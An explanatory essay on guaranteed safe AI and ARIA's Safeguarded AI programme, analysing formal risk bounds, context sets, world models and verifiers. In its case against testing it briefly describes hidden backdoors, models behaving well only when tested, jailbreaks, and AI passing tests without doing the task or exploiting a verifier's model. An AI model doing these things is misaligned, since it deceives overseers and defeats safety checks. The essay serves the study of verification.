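# Proving that an AI system's outcomes are acceptable with extremely high probability in every relevant deployment context

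## The claim and where it comes from

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals in AI safety research. Before deploying an AI system, developers would produce a mathematical argument that its probability of causing harm is below some limit. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass rigorous safety certification, while developers of the most capable AI models rely mostly on testing.

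In a post on the forum LessWrong on 20 May 2024, Paul W explained the safety plan of David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as "davidad". Paul W wrote that formal proofs would show that "across all pertinent deployment scenarios" the results of what the AI does "are acceptable with extremely high probability". A footnote to the word "all" reads, "Yes, we would really like to cover all of them."

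That footnote states a goal but gives no method for listing the scenarios, no test for which are relevant, and no number for "extremely high". The post's author warned that it was one person's reading of Dalrymple's ideas. In a forum comment, Paul W ruled out any "100% guarantee" because the plan aims only at "probabilistic bounds within the model". Dalrymple's own wording is more exact. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), uses a formula to call for a limit on the probability of an unsafe course of events that holds for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

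### The parts of the proof

A proof of this kind might cover an AI program that controls a regional power grid. Every few seconds, the program reads the state of the grid and decides how much each power station should generate. A *deployment context* describes the circumstances in which the program runs. It fixes some facts, such as which lines are out for maintenance, and leaves others, such as tomorrow's cloud cover, to chance. The *context set* contains all the contexts for which the guarantee should hold.

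The developers then need a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. For the grid, it would contain equations for power flow, probabilities for demand and equipment faults, and ranges for quantities whose probabilities nobody can justify. They also need a *specification*, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It could require that no district lose power for more than ten minutes in the coming year. Someone must also choose a *risk threshold*, such as one in ten thousand. The *verifier* is the procedure that establishes how far the controller meets the specification, relative to the world model. If it succeeds, it produces a proof that the probability of a longer outage is at most one in ten thousand in every context in the set.

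Finding that proof could be very hard, so Dalrymple wants powerful AI systems to search for it. People would not have to trust these systems, because a separate program, the proof checker, would examine what they produce. Their output must include a *certificate*, a mathematical object whose validity implies the bound. The checker should be simple enough for people to understand and verify by hand. If a proof is faulty or deliberately misleading, it fails the check and the controller is not connected to the grid. People still have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, and the world model is likely to be by far the largest and messiest of these. ARIA (2024) called the safeguard as a whole a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed guardrails for a given application.

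The verifier can also help with training. When it finds circumstances in which the controller breaks the specification, developers can add them to the training examples, and over time training should favour controllers that are easy to verify. How useful those controllers would be is an open question. The system also has to perform its task; otherwise, Paul W remarked, "a sponge would do". Dalrymple wanted a certified controller to beat uncertified ones, at first only in simulation, on both performance and resilience to bad events.

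### Why outcomes need a world model

Some useful properties can be verified without a world model. For example, the grid's engineers may want the controller never to order a power station to exceed its rated output. This property concerns only the program's numerical inputs and outputs, so a verifier can check it by examining the program alone. The same is true of adversarial robustness, which means that a tiny change to an input does not flip the output.

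"No district loses power" is a different sort of statement, because its truth depends on more than the controller's output. The same order to send more electricity along the northern line may be harmless on a mild afternoon but start a chain of failures when a storm has just brought down the line beside it. The controller's code can't show what a falling tree does to a transmission line, so someone has to supply a description of what happens after the output leaves the program. Dalrymple therefore held that specifications of inputs and outputs cannot express "any physical kind of safety". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes input-output relations from what it calls input-outcome relations.

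How much detail the world model needs depends on the specification and on where the system will run. A grid model, for example, can presumably leave out most of what happens inside the houses it supplies. But Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system is demanding. It says the world model should cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should err towards including too many possibilities. This is a more technical version of the "all" in the forum post. A proof based on a model that omits ice on the lines is still valid, but it has little bearing on a grid in January. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, which requires a modelling language that humans can read and that can also be used in proofs.

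### The case against relying on tests

Proponents think a proof is worth the effort because thorough testing would not be enough. Their basic reason is that testers can only try a finite number of cases.

Dalrymple considered two common practices, evaluations ("evals") and red-teaming. In an eval, the evaluator fixes a finite set of prompts, samples the model's answers, estimates how often they are unsafe and compares the estimate with a threshold. A failure found this way is solid evidence of a problem, but a clean result gives very little confidence about kinds of prompts that the set did not include. Users also build programs around a model that call it repeatedly and feed its answers back into it ("scaffolding"), and the number of possible arrangements grows even faster than the number of possible prompts. In red-teaming, skilled people use their ingenuity to try to provoke the worst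 behaviour they can, but their time is expensive and they cannot try everything either.

Dalrymple and colleagues added cases where testing can fall short. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated in detail over several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, and use cryptography to make it very hard to detect without the trigger. Attackers will look for the inputs that testers missed. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. Conditions also change after testing. If human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, a safety record from earlier years may no longer be a good guide.

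A proof instead covers a whole set of cases at once, much as a line of algebra establishes something about every number without anyone trying them one by one. Dalrymple made a related argument about AI-written software in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). An AI system can learn to pass a list of tests without doing the task, but it has a harder time getting incorrect software past a trusted proof checker, because it must prove the software correct "for all cases – not just test cases".

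Dalrymple and colleagues also made a historical argument. They noted that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows the value of theory, but it slightly overstates the case for proof in AI, because engineers could learn from the bridges that fell, and an AI system, unlike a bridge, may search for gaps in the theory its designers used.

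This seems to be a sound argument against inferring that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. It gives less support to the claim that a proof would close the gap, because a proof covers an untested input only if the input belongs to the context set and the world model describes its consequences correctly. Modellers may well overlook the same circumstances that testers do. Unlike a test suite, though, a proof offers complete coverage inside a boundary that people can inspect and argue about. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a safety case may rest on empirical evidence, theory or both, and they describe ways to get stronger bounds from experiments. But they argue that experiments always depend on strong assumptions, above all that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use, and that those assumptions will probably not be reliable enough for more dangerous systems.

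### From the Open Agency Architecture to the 2026 thesis

Dalrymple first circulated the plan as the Open Agency Architecture, which rested on several hypotheses. One was that people could build a world model accurate enough to get humanity through the most dangerous period of AI development, and still understand it as they understand existing science. Another was that they could identify comprehensible features of the future that, if kept within limits, would make human survival very likely. He found all the hypotheses plausible, and he expected that if any were false, the failure would show up before deployment and do no damage. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, is a longer public explanation that Dalrymple proofread.

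The ARIA thesis followed in February 2024 and largely replaced the earlier draft. The programme had a budget of £59m, according to ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*. The work had three strands: tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates, machine learning to produce systems that those tools could verify, and applications such as grid balancing and clinical trials.

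The programme also had a political purpose. Dalrymple hoped to create a global scientific consensus that the most advanced AI could be useful even if run only under arrangements with quantitative guarantees. He used a simplified game-theoretic model in which rivals decide whether to commit to such a restriction. Cooperation becomes a rational choice if the restricted period is short enough (under 15 years) and restricted AI delivers enough during that period (more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI). In a revised version of the thesis, Dalrymple put current perceptions at 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would shift them to 13 years and 6%. All these figures are unmeasured inputs to an argument.

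In May 2024, the same month as the forum post, Dalrymple and colleagues named the wider family of approaches and gave it a general definition. The seventeen authors included Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning pioneer, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Their definition is looser than the forum post's sentence. It accepts a formal proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right answer with more computation. Dalrymple made a similar allowance in the revised thesis, if the method included adversarial training. Knowing that an estimate will eventually converge isn't enough to know how far off it is on the day of deployment.

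The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. The machine-learning strand was meant to develop abilities that he now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the teams applying for the strand's main phase would succeed. ARIA stopped the selection close to the application deadline and instead widened the tools strand from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other kinds of mathematical assurance.

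Nora Ammann, formerly the programme's technical specialist and now its director, set out the new direction in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis under that title, she reported that £18 million once earmarked for machine learning had gone to the tools. She also judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so she replaced that near-term aim with making society more resilient to advanced AI. She kept the mathematical core, in which a specification can be an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, and a certificate is the evidence that a system meets its specification.

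The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate in the ARIA interview was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall would be valuable, but much of its correctness depends on which messages it lets through, which is a claim about outputs. Success would be better evidence that the proof tools work than that anyone can model a power grid in a storm. Ammann plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

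## Writing the guarantee as a formula

"Acceptable with extremely high probability" in "all pertinent deployment scenarios" can mean several things, and a system may satisfy one of them while failing another. Dalrymple committed himself to one meaning by writing a formula. With ε for the risk threshold, which ARIA writes as p%, it comes to this:

For every C in I: P(trajectory is unsafe | AI system, C) ≤ ε

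C is a deployment context and I is the infinite set of contexts. Choosing that set is a separate problem. The trajectory is the whole course of events once the system starts running in C, so a blackout three weeks after a bad decision counts as much as an immediate one. The original formula has an E, for expected value, and a box labelled "Trajectory is unsafe?" that outputs 1 for an unsafe trajectory and 0 for a safe one. Because the output is always 1 or 0, its expected value is the probability that the trajectory is unsafe. The accessible edition of Dalrymple's thesis explains the E as "Evaluations", which can't be right.

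The context C after the vertical bar doesn't need a probability of its own, unlike the event after the bar in a textbook conditional probability. Choosing a context determines which probabilities apply, much as choosing a die determines the odds of rolling a six. The guarantee can therefore require a grid controller to survive an ice storm without anyone estimating how often ice storms happen, and a rare context counts as much as a common one.

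The thesis calls C "initial conditions", but C makes more sense as a starting state together with the rules for how the surroundings respond to the AI system. The thesis's diagram shows C as a U-shaped box around the system, feeding it inputs and receiving its outputs, and a starting state alone can't react to outputs. C would therefore include both which lines are out of service and how the remaining lines heat up when the controller sends more current through them.

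Dalrymple wrote the ordinary eval in the same notation, but without a "for every" in front. An eval combines the results from all its prompts into one estimate, so a prompt that always produces a dangerous answer can barely change the estimate when thousands of others produce harmless ones.

### Bounds with a precondition

A proof about a whole grid will probably consist of many smaller proofs about its parts. For these, Dalrymple gave a conditional form:

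For every θ in Θ: l(θ) ≤ P(B holds at time t₁ | A holds at time t₀) ≤ u(θ)

A is a precondition on the state of some subsystem, B is a postcondition on its later state, and θ stands for the parameters the claim depends on. Suppose θ is the outdoor temperature. A might be the condition that one northern line is down and the reserve stations are running at 6 p.m., and B the condition that some district has no power at 7 p.m. A certificate could then establish that the probability of B is at most one in a million at 10°C and at most one in 50,000 at −15°C. The lower limit l is useful when B is something desirable, such as a backup generator starting when it should.

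The first formula is nearly a special case of this one. Let θ be the context, let A mean "the system starts running in C", let B mean "something unsafe has happened by the end of the time horizon", and let l = 0 and u = ε. However, B can only refer to the state at t₁. The state of the grid in December doesn't show that there was a long outage in March, so the modeller has to add a record to the state, such as a flag that flips at the first long outage and never flips back.

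A conditional bound also gives no information about evenings when A is false. If the reserve stations aren't running, the certificate above doesn't apply, and the controller itself may have shut them down. A full guarantee therefore needs a bound on the probability that A is false as well.

Ammann's 2026 thesis drops these formulas and describes specifications as "probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries". Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "the voltage stays above this level until the backup has started", so it can replace A, B and the two times.

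### Definition B.1

The most general formal statement is in an appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In Definition B.1, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a guaranteed safe AI system as a combination of four objects:

- The policy π is the AI system itself, seen as a function. It takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next action.
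- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. If the set has one member, m is an ordinary probabilistic model. A larger set expresses uncertainty that nobody can reduce to a single probability.
- The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
- The verifier V takes the policy and the world model, computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and returns a set of numbers between 0 and 1.

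The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in "some permissible set". The definition leaves open what ψ(π, m) measures. To get something like ARIA's formula, let ψ(π, m) be the highest probability the world model allows for an unsafe trajectory, and let the permissible set run from 0 to ε. If ε is 0.0001 and the verifier returns the interval from 0 to 0.00008, the system qualifies.

It passes if the verifier is right. But the definition lets V merely estimate the value, so it doesn't ensure that the returned set contains the true value. A usable guarantee has to include this requirement, which logicians call soundness.

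The formula also has no variable for the context C or the starting state. ψ depends on a policy and a world model, and m depends on a state and an action, so contexts have to enter indirectly. One way is to make the context part of the starting state. For example, the state can include "northern line out for maintenance", and ψ can take the worst case over all the starting states in the context set. The other way is to have m return, for each state and action, every distribution that any of the contexts would permit.

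The two routes can give different answers. A fact stored in the state persists until something in the model changes it. With a set of distributions, the choice at one step doesn't constrain the choice at the next, so the model allows a line that is iced over at noon, bare at five past and iced over again at ten past. A bound that covers such unrealistic sequences is still valid, but it may be so pessimistic that a good controller fails the check.

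*Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the model is wrong. That is true of every proof relative to a model, though the paper places the faulty model inside the agent, whereas the model in Definition B.1 is the one the verifier uses. The paper also objects that the definition checks a fixed pair of policy and model and ignores learning. This seems only half right. Since π takes the entire history as input, a system that learns by a fixed rule during deployment still counts as one policy, and a proof could in principle cover it. If the developers retrain the system on new data by a procedure outside π, the new policy needs a new proof.

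There also seems to be a misprint in a footnote, where Dalrymple and colleagues allow a verifier that never finishes but produces "a sequence of increasingly accurate estimates". They require V(t) ⊆ V(t′) whenever t ≤ t′, where V(t) is the verifier's output after time t. This makes the later set contain the earlier one, when the earlier set should contain the later one. If the verifier has narrowed the risk to between 0 and 0.2 after a minute, an hour's work should shrink that interval, perhaps to between 0 and 0.03. Under the printed rule, the interval could only stay the same or widen. The printed order would suit a verifier that listed the values it had ruled out, but here the output is an estimate of the value itself.

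The sensible condition is that V(t′) ⊆ V(t) whenever t ≤ t′, and that every set contains the true value. Once the interval fits inside the permissible set, it stays there, so developers can stop the verifier at that point. Soundness matters even more under this condition, because once an interval excludes the true value, every later interval does too.

### Four guarantees that sound alike

Write r(C) for the probability of an unsafe trajectory in context C. A developer who announces "a risk of at most ε across all contexts" could mean any of these:

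- Average risk: the mean of r(C), weighted by how likely each context is, is at most ε.
- Risk in each context: r(C) is at most ε for every C in I. This is ARIA's formula.
- Joint risk: the probability that the system fails in at least one context is at most ε.
- A bound with confidence: someone inferred a bound of ε from data, using a method that yields a true bound at least 1−δ of the time.

An example with 1,000 equally likely contexts and two systems shows how much they differ. The brittle system always fails in one context and never fails in the others. The even system fails 0.1% of the time in every context. The joint risk assumes that each system runs once in every context and that failures are independent.

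| | Brittle system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk in the worst context | 100% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 contexts | 100% | 63% |

With a threshold of 0.1%, both systems pass on average risk, only the even one passes in every context, and both fail by a wide margin on joint risk. Testing may not reveal the difference between them. If testers draw a context at random for each run and record only pass or fail, both systems fail one run in a thousand, however long the testing continues. To tell the systems apart, testers would also have to record the context of each failure.

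#### Averages

He, Fan and colleagues (2025) defended averaging in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, a paper about AI that controls physical machines such as cars and robots. They wanted developers to prove that the failure rate, averaged over the distribution of scenarios, is below a threshold. They were arguing mainly against the older goal of proving that no scenario ever ends in failure, which they thought takes too much computation and is too conservative for complex systems. They noted that after decades of work, nobody can prove that a self-driving car will never crash.

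That objection doesn't apply directly to ARIA's formula, which tolerates failures in every context as long as they are rare. The formula doesn't let low risk in safe contexts offset high risk in dangerous ones. It also doesn't depend on how the contexts are weighted. If the operators move the controller to a colder region, its average risk may change even though the controller hasn't, but a bound that holds in each context still holds, provided the set of contexts included the colder conditions.

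*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this problem with a doctor who gives each patient a predicted range for the effect of a drug. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients. As the paper notes, accurate predictions for other people would not reassure a young patient.

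*Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying language-model systems, reports bounds on the probability of a safe response to each of ten prompts when the prompt is combined with randomly sampled jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safeguards). For the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average lower bound was 52%, but for three of the prompts the lower bound was zero and the upper bound was 21%. Someone who saw only the average would not know that the model's responses to those three prompts are probably unsafe.

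An average gives some protection to groups of contexts that are common enough. Suppose the average risk is a, and some group of contexts has total weight w. The group contributes w times its own risk to the average, so its own risk can be at most a/w. This is Barber and colleagues' argument, applied to failures instead of prediction errors. In the example, a is 0.1% and each context has a weight of 0.1%, so the limit for a single context is 100%, which the brittle system reaches. To guarantee 1% in every context this way, the developers would have to reduce the average to 0.001%. In an infinite family where each context has zero weight, the average gives no limit for a single context.

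Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the underlying distribution, no method for constructing prediction intervals can do much better than this crude route through the average, even if the guarantee only has to hold for groups above a minimum size. If it has to hold at every point, the intervals become infinitely wide almost everywhere unless individual points have positive probability. This is because, however many patients the doctor has examined, something could change abruptly at exactly the next patient's age and blood pressure. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) likewise concludes that a useful method must either assume some structure or settle for a guarantee that holds only in the limit of infinite data.

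The theorem is about prediction intervals, but the same reasoning seems to apply to risk, so something has to connect the tested contexts with the untested ones. In ARIA's scheme, the world model connects them.

#### The order of the quantifiers

ARIA's formula means "for every context, the system is probably safe". The joint guarantee is much stronger and means "probably, the system is safe in every context". The forum post's sentence could be read as either. The even system meets ARIA's formula with a failure limit of 0.1% per context, but it has a 63% chance of being unsafe in at least one context.

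Any system with a joint risk of at most ε also has a risk of at most ε in each context, since a failure in one context is a failure somewhere. The simplest way to bound the joint risk using the risks in each context is to add them up, but then a joint risk of 0.1% over 1,000 contexts requires a risk of one in a million in each. With infinitely many contexts, the sum may be infinite. Unlike ARIA's formula, the joint version also needs a description of how failures in different contexts are related. If all 1,000 failures had the same cause and always happened together, the even system's joint risk would be 0.1% instead of 63%.

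Which risk matters to a developer depends on the deployment. For a single controller that will operate in one context, the risk in each context is the natural quantity. A company that installs copies in 1,000 towns on the same day has good reason to care about the joint risk.

#### ε and δ

The threshold ε limits how often the system fails, while δ is the maximum probability that the method used to compute the bound gives a wrong one. For example, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to sample a model's outputs and compute an interval for its probability of producing something harmful. With δ set to 0.01, the procedure yields an interval that contains the true probability at least 99% of the time, but the interval for a particular model may still be wrong.

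Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, put both numbers in one formula:

Pr{risk ≤ ε} ≥ 1−δ

(They write η for δ.) In one of their test cases, a simulated drone has to reach a target zone without hitting obstacles, in wind that varies between environments. They trained a policy on 300 sampled environments and checked it on another 300, using up to a million simulated flights in each. With 99% confidence, the policy succeeds with probability at least 71% in all but 2.7% of environments.

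The three percentages in that sentence refer to different sources of chance. The 71% refers to chance within a single flight once the wind conditions are fixed. The 2.7%, which is the formula's ε, refers to the draw of a new environment. The 99% refers to the draw of the sample environments and flights used to compute the bound. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover every context. The drone could crash on every flight in up to 2.7% of environments, and the result would still be correct. The paper uses a probabilistic guarantee over environments because worst-case assumptions over all possible winds can be too conservative.

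A tiny ε can't make up for a large δ. Before anyone has collected the data, the system's probability of failure could be as high as ε+δ with a bound obtained this way, because the bound doesn't limit the true risk in the unlucky fraction δ of cases. If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the sum is about 1%.

Combining the two into one average is also risky. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) points out that a method with a good average over data sets can still have a substantial chance of giving a completely unreliable result. For example, a method with an average error of 5% might be perfect on 95% of data sets and always wrong on the rest. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that a good average doesn't rule out poor results on an unlucky data set or for a particular subgroup, and these two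 problems need separate remedies.

A proof that starts from a given world model has no δ, since it involves no sampling. But if the modellers estimated the model's fault rates from maintenance records, the guarantee needs a δ after all, because those records are a sample.

### Who moves first

ARIA's formula puts the system before the context, so one controller has to work in every context. The reverse order would require only that each context have some controller that works in it, which is much easier to satisfy and much less useful. For example, the best route for Schnitzer and colleagues' drone is short in light wind and a long detour in strong wind. If the drone can't measure the wind, it needs a single policy for both, and will probably have to take the detour in light wind too. Schnitzer and colleagues note that some earlier work guaranteed only that a good policy exists for an environment,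 without producing one that works across environments.

This order offers some protection against attackers. If someone studies the finished controller and then brings about the worst context in I, a bound on the risk in each context still applies, but a bound on the average doesn't, because the attacker has changed the weights on the contexts. In the 1,000-context example, this raises the brittle system's risk from 0.1% to 100%. He and colleagues accept this point. They average over things the system barely affects, such as the weather, and assume a reasonable worst case for things that respond to it, such as people trying to defeat its safety measures.

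An attacker who keeps watching after the system has started is harder to deal with. Suppose the controller tosses a coin each evening to decide which of two lines will carry the load, and a saboteur can cut one line. In the two obvious contexts, "the saboteur cuts the east line" and "the saboteur cuts the west line", the risk is 50%, so both pass a threshold of 50%. But if the saboteur can see which line the controller chose before cutting one, the risk is 100%. The formula covers this case only if the set I contains a third context, "the saboteur cuts whichever line is in use". The U-shaped C allows such a context because it can represent one that receives the system's actions and responds to them, which a list of starting states cannot.

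*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with the same structure. An agent tries to maximize its reward while "nature", an imaginary opponent, picks the worst value for the agent of an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature chooses after seeing the agent's action, the best reward the agent can guarantee is 30. If nature has to choose first and the other rules stay the same, the best guaranteed reward is 150.

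The guarantee can also depend on how often nature may choose. Bovy and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone. A dented blade makes it drift with some unknown but constant probability, so nature chooses once. The wind keeps changing, so nature chooses again at every step. An intermediate case is a town that experiments with the positions of its drone detectors for a while and then leaves them in place. As *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains, choosing once and choosing repeatedly give the same worst case in an important class of models, where the agent sees the full state of the world and the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest. Bovy and colleagues found that the worst cases can differ when the agent sees only part of the state. In one of their examples, the guaranteed reward is 66⅔ if nature chooses once and 65½ if it can choose repeatedly.

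This small difference matters for Definition B.1, where the policy sees observations rather than the state. The definition gives the world model a set of distributions at each step but doesn't specify whether a choice from that set must stay fixed once made. Two verifiers could therefore interpret the same world model differently and report different risks, even if both proofs are correct.

### What a complete statement must fix

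Anyone who wants to check or compare guarantees of this kind needs to find the following in them:

- The exact system, including any randomness in its choices and any learning during deployment.
- The context set I, with what each context fixes, what it leaves to chance and how it responds to the system.
- The world model, and whether contexts enter it through the initial state or through the set of distributions.
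- The definition of an unsafe trajectory, and the time horizon over which it applies.
- Any preconditions, with a separate bound on the probability that they fail.
- Whether ε limits the average risk, the risk in each context or the joint risk. An average also needs its weights, and a joint risk needs an account of how failures are related.
- What an attacker, or nature, can see before choosing, and whether it can choose again later.
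- The value of ε.
- The value of δ and the data it refers to, if any part of the argument rests on samples.
- A verifier whose output provably contains the true value, and the range of outputs that counts as a pass.

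## Which deployment contexts are relevant

The guarantee covers only the contexts in the set I, and the worst-case formula doesn't determine which contexts belong in I. If a grid company leaves out ice storms, its bound doesn't apply during one, but if it includes every disaster anyone can imagine, no controller will pass. Developers can choose which contexts to include in at least four ways.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

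Makers of driverless cars list the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", which are called its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces this definition from SAE J3016, the engineering standard for levels of driving automation. The domain can restrict weather, geography and time of day, and it can require the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), known as ISO 34503, supplies a hierarchy of terms and a format for writing such lists. Its "scenery elements", for example, include the shape of the drivable area and its lanes, signs, edges and surface. A domain can be very narrow. An online vocabulary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a system that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings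 are good and there is no construction work.

Lists of conditions are practical because a regulator can copy one into a permit, and a car can check many of the items with its sensors or a map. Developers can also shorten the list to fit their evidence. The University of York notes in its guidance on autonomous systems that developers may need to restrict the defined conditions further if they can't demonstrate enough safety within them.

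The main weakness of a list is that it constrains only the features its writers named. If no entry mentions low sun, the domain includes it, whether or not anyone designed for it. A list also leaves out information that a proof requires. An entry such as "light rain" doesn't specify how much the rain lengthens braking distances or how often it turns heavy. ISO has a separate term, "target operational domain", for the conditions the vehicle is likely to meet in use. The guarantee doesn't cover any of those conditions that fall outside the list.

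Dalrymple's context set is infinite, so nobody could write it out case by case. He called its members "plausible initial conditions". They would come from a workflow he diagrammed, in which AI models would use conversations with scientists and expert users, published papers and data to propose changes to a shared body of mathematical models. People would review every change, as programmers review changes to code. The context set is part of the full safety specification, so it would go through the same review.

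A mathematical description can cover ranges and combinations of conditions. For the grid, it might include every temperature from −25°C to 40°C, with any two lines out of service, at any level of demand the region has ever had. But "plausible" has no exact definition. Leaving out a context as implausible requires judging it unlikely, although the formula was supposed to work without probabilities for contexts. That judgement is easy to defend for a meteorite strike on the control room and harder for the loss of three lines at once, which is rare but can result from a single storm. Dalrymple reduced the difficulty by looking for tractable problems. His criteria for early applications include a solid scientific understanding of the subject and outcomes "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions".

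Developers can also state assumptions and let I contain every context that satisfies them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that translates programs from one language to another. The world model consists of constraints on the programs' inputs and an account of what an attacker can and can't do. The developers don't have to think of each attack in advance, as long as the attacker has only the stated powers. For the grid, the assumptions might be that at most two lines fail in any hour and that demand never rises by more than 5% in ten minutes. Such assumptions give I an exact boundary and let it include circumstances that nobody has imagined. But developers can easily write an assumption that they can't check, and it may fail just when people most need protection.

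The widest set of deployment contexts contains every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 has no world model, and the assumptions stay implicit in the training data. Level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 uses models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, but it requires the specification to hold in all possible worlds.

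A Level 5 proof contains no claims about the world, so it can't be wrong about it. It can therefore only establish things that stay true whatever happens, such as limits on the controller's own outputs. It can't establish that no district loses power, because in some possible worlds every transmission line melts, and no controller could then keep the power on.

The developers could make the specification conditional, such as "if at most two lines fail, no district loses power". This holds in all possible worlds exactly when the unconditional version holds in all worlds where at most two lines fail. A Level 5 proof of a conditional specification therefore establishes the same thing as a proof over a context set defined by assumptions, but the assumptions have to appear in the specification, where people can see them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to mix levels within one system,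 such as Level 5 for sensors and weaker models for social phenomena.

Level 5 means something else in driving. iTeh's *Road Vehicles*, a page for buyers of the ISO standard, describes a Level 5 car's domain as unlimited because the car can operate everywhere. "Everywhere" presumably means on all actual roads, a far narrower range than all possible worlds.

### How much a context should fix

Developers also have to decide how much detail each context contains. If the world is deterministic and each context C describes its present state completely, including any random numbers the controller will draw, then the system either fails in that context or doesn't. The probability of an unsafe trajectory, r(C), is therefore either 1 or 0, and for any ε below 1, r(C) ≤ ε holds only if r(C) is 0. Thresholds of one in ten thousand and 99% would both require that the system never fail. A probabilistic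 guarantee therefore needs contexts that don't fully determine the outcome.

The claim depends on what each context leaves to chance. Suppose that in one context the wind is blowing at 70 km/h and one of the two northern lines is out for maintenance. There is a one-in-20,000 chance that a tree will bring down the other line, in which case a district will lose power for an hour. If nothing else can go wrong, r(C) is 0.00005 and the controller passes a threshold of 0.0001. If we split this context into one where the tree falls and one where it doesn't, the risks are 1 and 0, so the same controller fails.

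In general, suppose a context C divides into finer contexts C₁, …, Cₖ, and let qᵢ be the probability of Cᵢ given C. Then:

r(C) = q₁r(C₁) + … + qₖr(Cₖ)

If a context C is split into finer contexts, the risk in C is a weighted average of their risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Splitting contexts can therefore make the guarantee harder to meet but never easier, and a developer could get a failing controller to pass by merging contexts without improving the controller. With the single context "the system is in use", the formula limits only the average risk, while if every context is a complete description, it requires that the system never fail. He and colleagues treat these two requirements as rival aims for a safety proof, but both also come from the same formula, applied to the least and most detailed contexts.

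The formula doesn't specify which point on that scale to choose, but some principles seem reasonable. A context should fix whatever the operators will know when they decide to run the system. For example, a bound averaged over every night of the year is of little use to operators who have a forecast of a storm tonight. A context should also fix anything an opponent can choose and anything whose probability nobody can justify. That leaves only events with well-established frequencies that nobody can foresee or control to be treated as random, such as the failure of a particular transformer in a particular hour.

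He and colleagues assign probability distributions only to variables that the AI system doesn't affect, such as the weather, even when an operator has a forecast. They also think developers can model surrounding drivers using data on ordinary traffic, but that model would be inaccurate if drivers adapted to self-driving cars.

### Leaving the context set

The description of a deployment context can become inaccurate while the system runs, and the system may be the cause. A grid controller could load a power line until it was hotter than any line in the data on which the model's equations are based. If it also set prices, it could lead thousands of households to buy batteries, and demand would then no longer follow the modelled pattern. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that such shifts will happen, because the use of powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

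The world model's predictions are not reliable outside the range where it has been accurate, even when it predicts acceptable outcomes. An equation fitted to lines below 90°C might predict that a line will work well at 130°C, and a verifier using that equation would then approve a controller that overheats lines. Training could make this worse if it rewards controllers for passing the verifier, because it will tend to favour those that exploit states where the model predicts better outcomes than would actually occur.

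The remedy is to count leaving as a failure. Let D be the set of states in which the world model is accurate. The developers then have to prove, using the model, that:

P(the trajectory becomes unsafe or leaves D before the time horizon) ≤ ε

This bound also holds in the real world. The model's probabilities are correct while a trajectory stays in D, so the probability it gives for the trajectory leaving D is correct too. Any real trajectory that becomes unsafe does so either while in D or after leaving it, and the bound includes both cases.

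Dalrymple and colleagues build this requirement into their most ambitious proposal, to verify AI systems against the basic laws of physics. The specification would also have to keep the system within the domain where current theories are known to be accurate. They add that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

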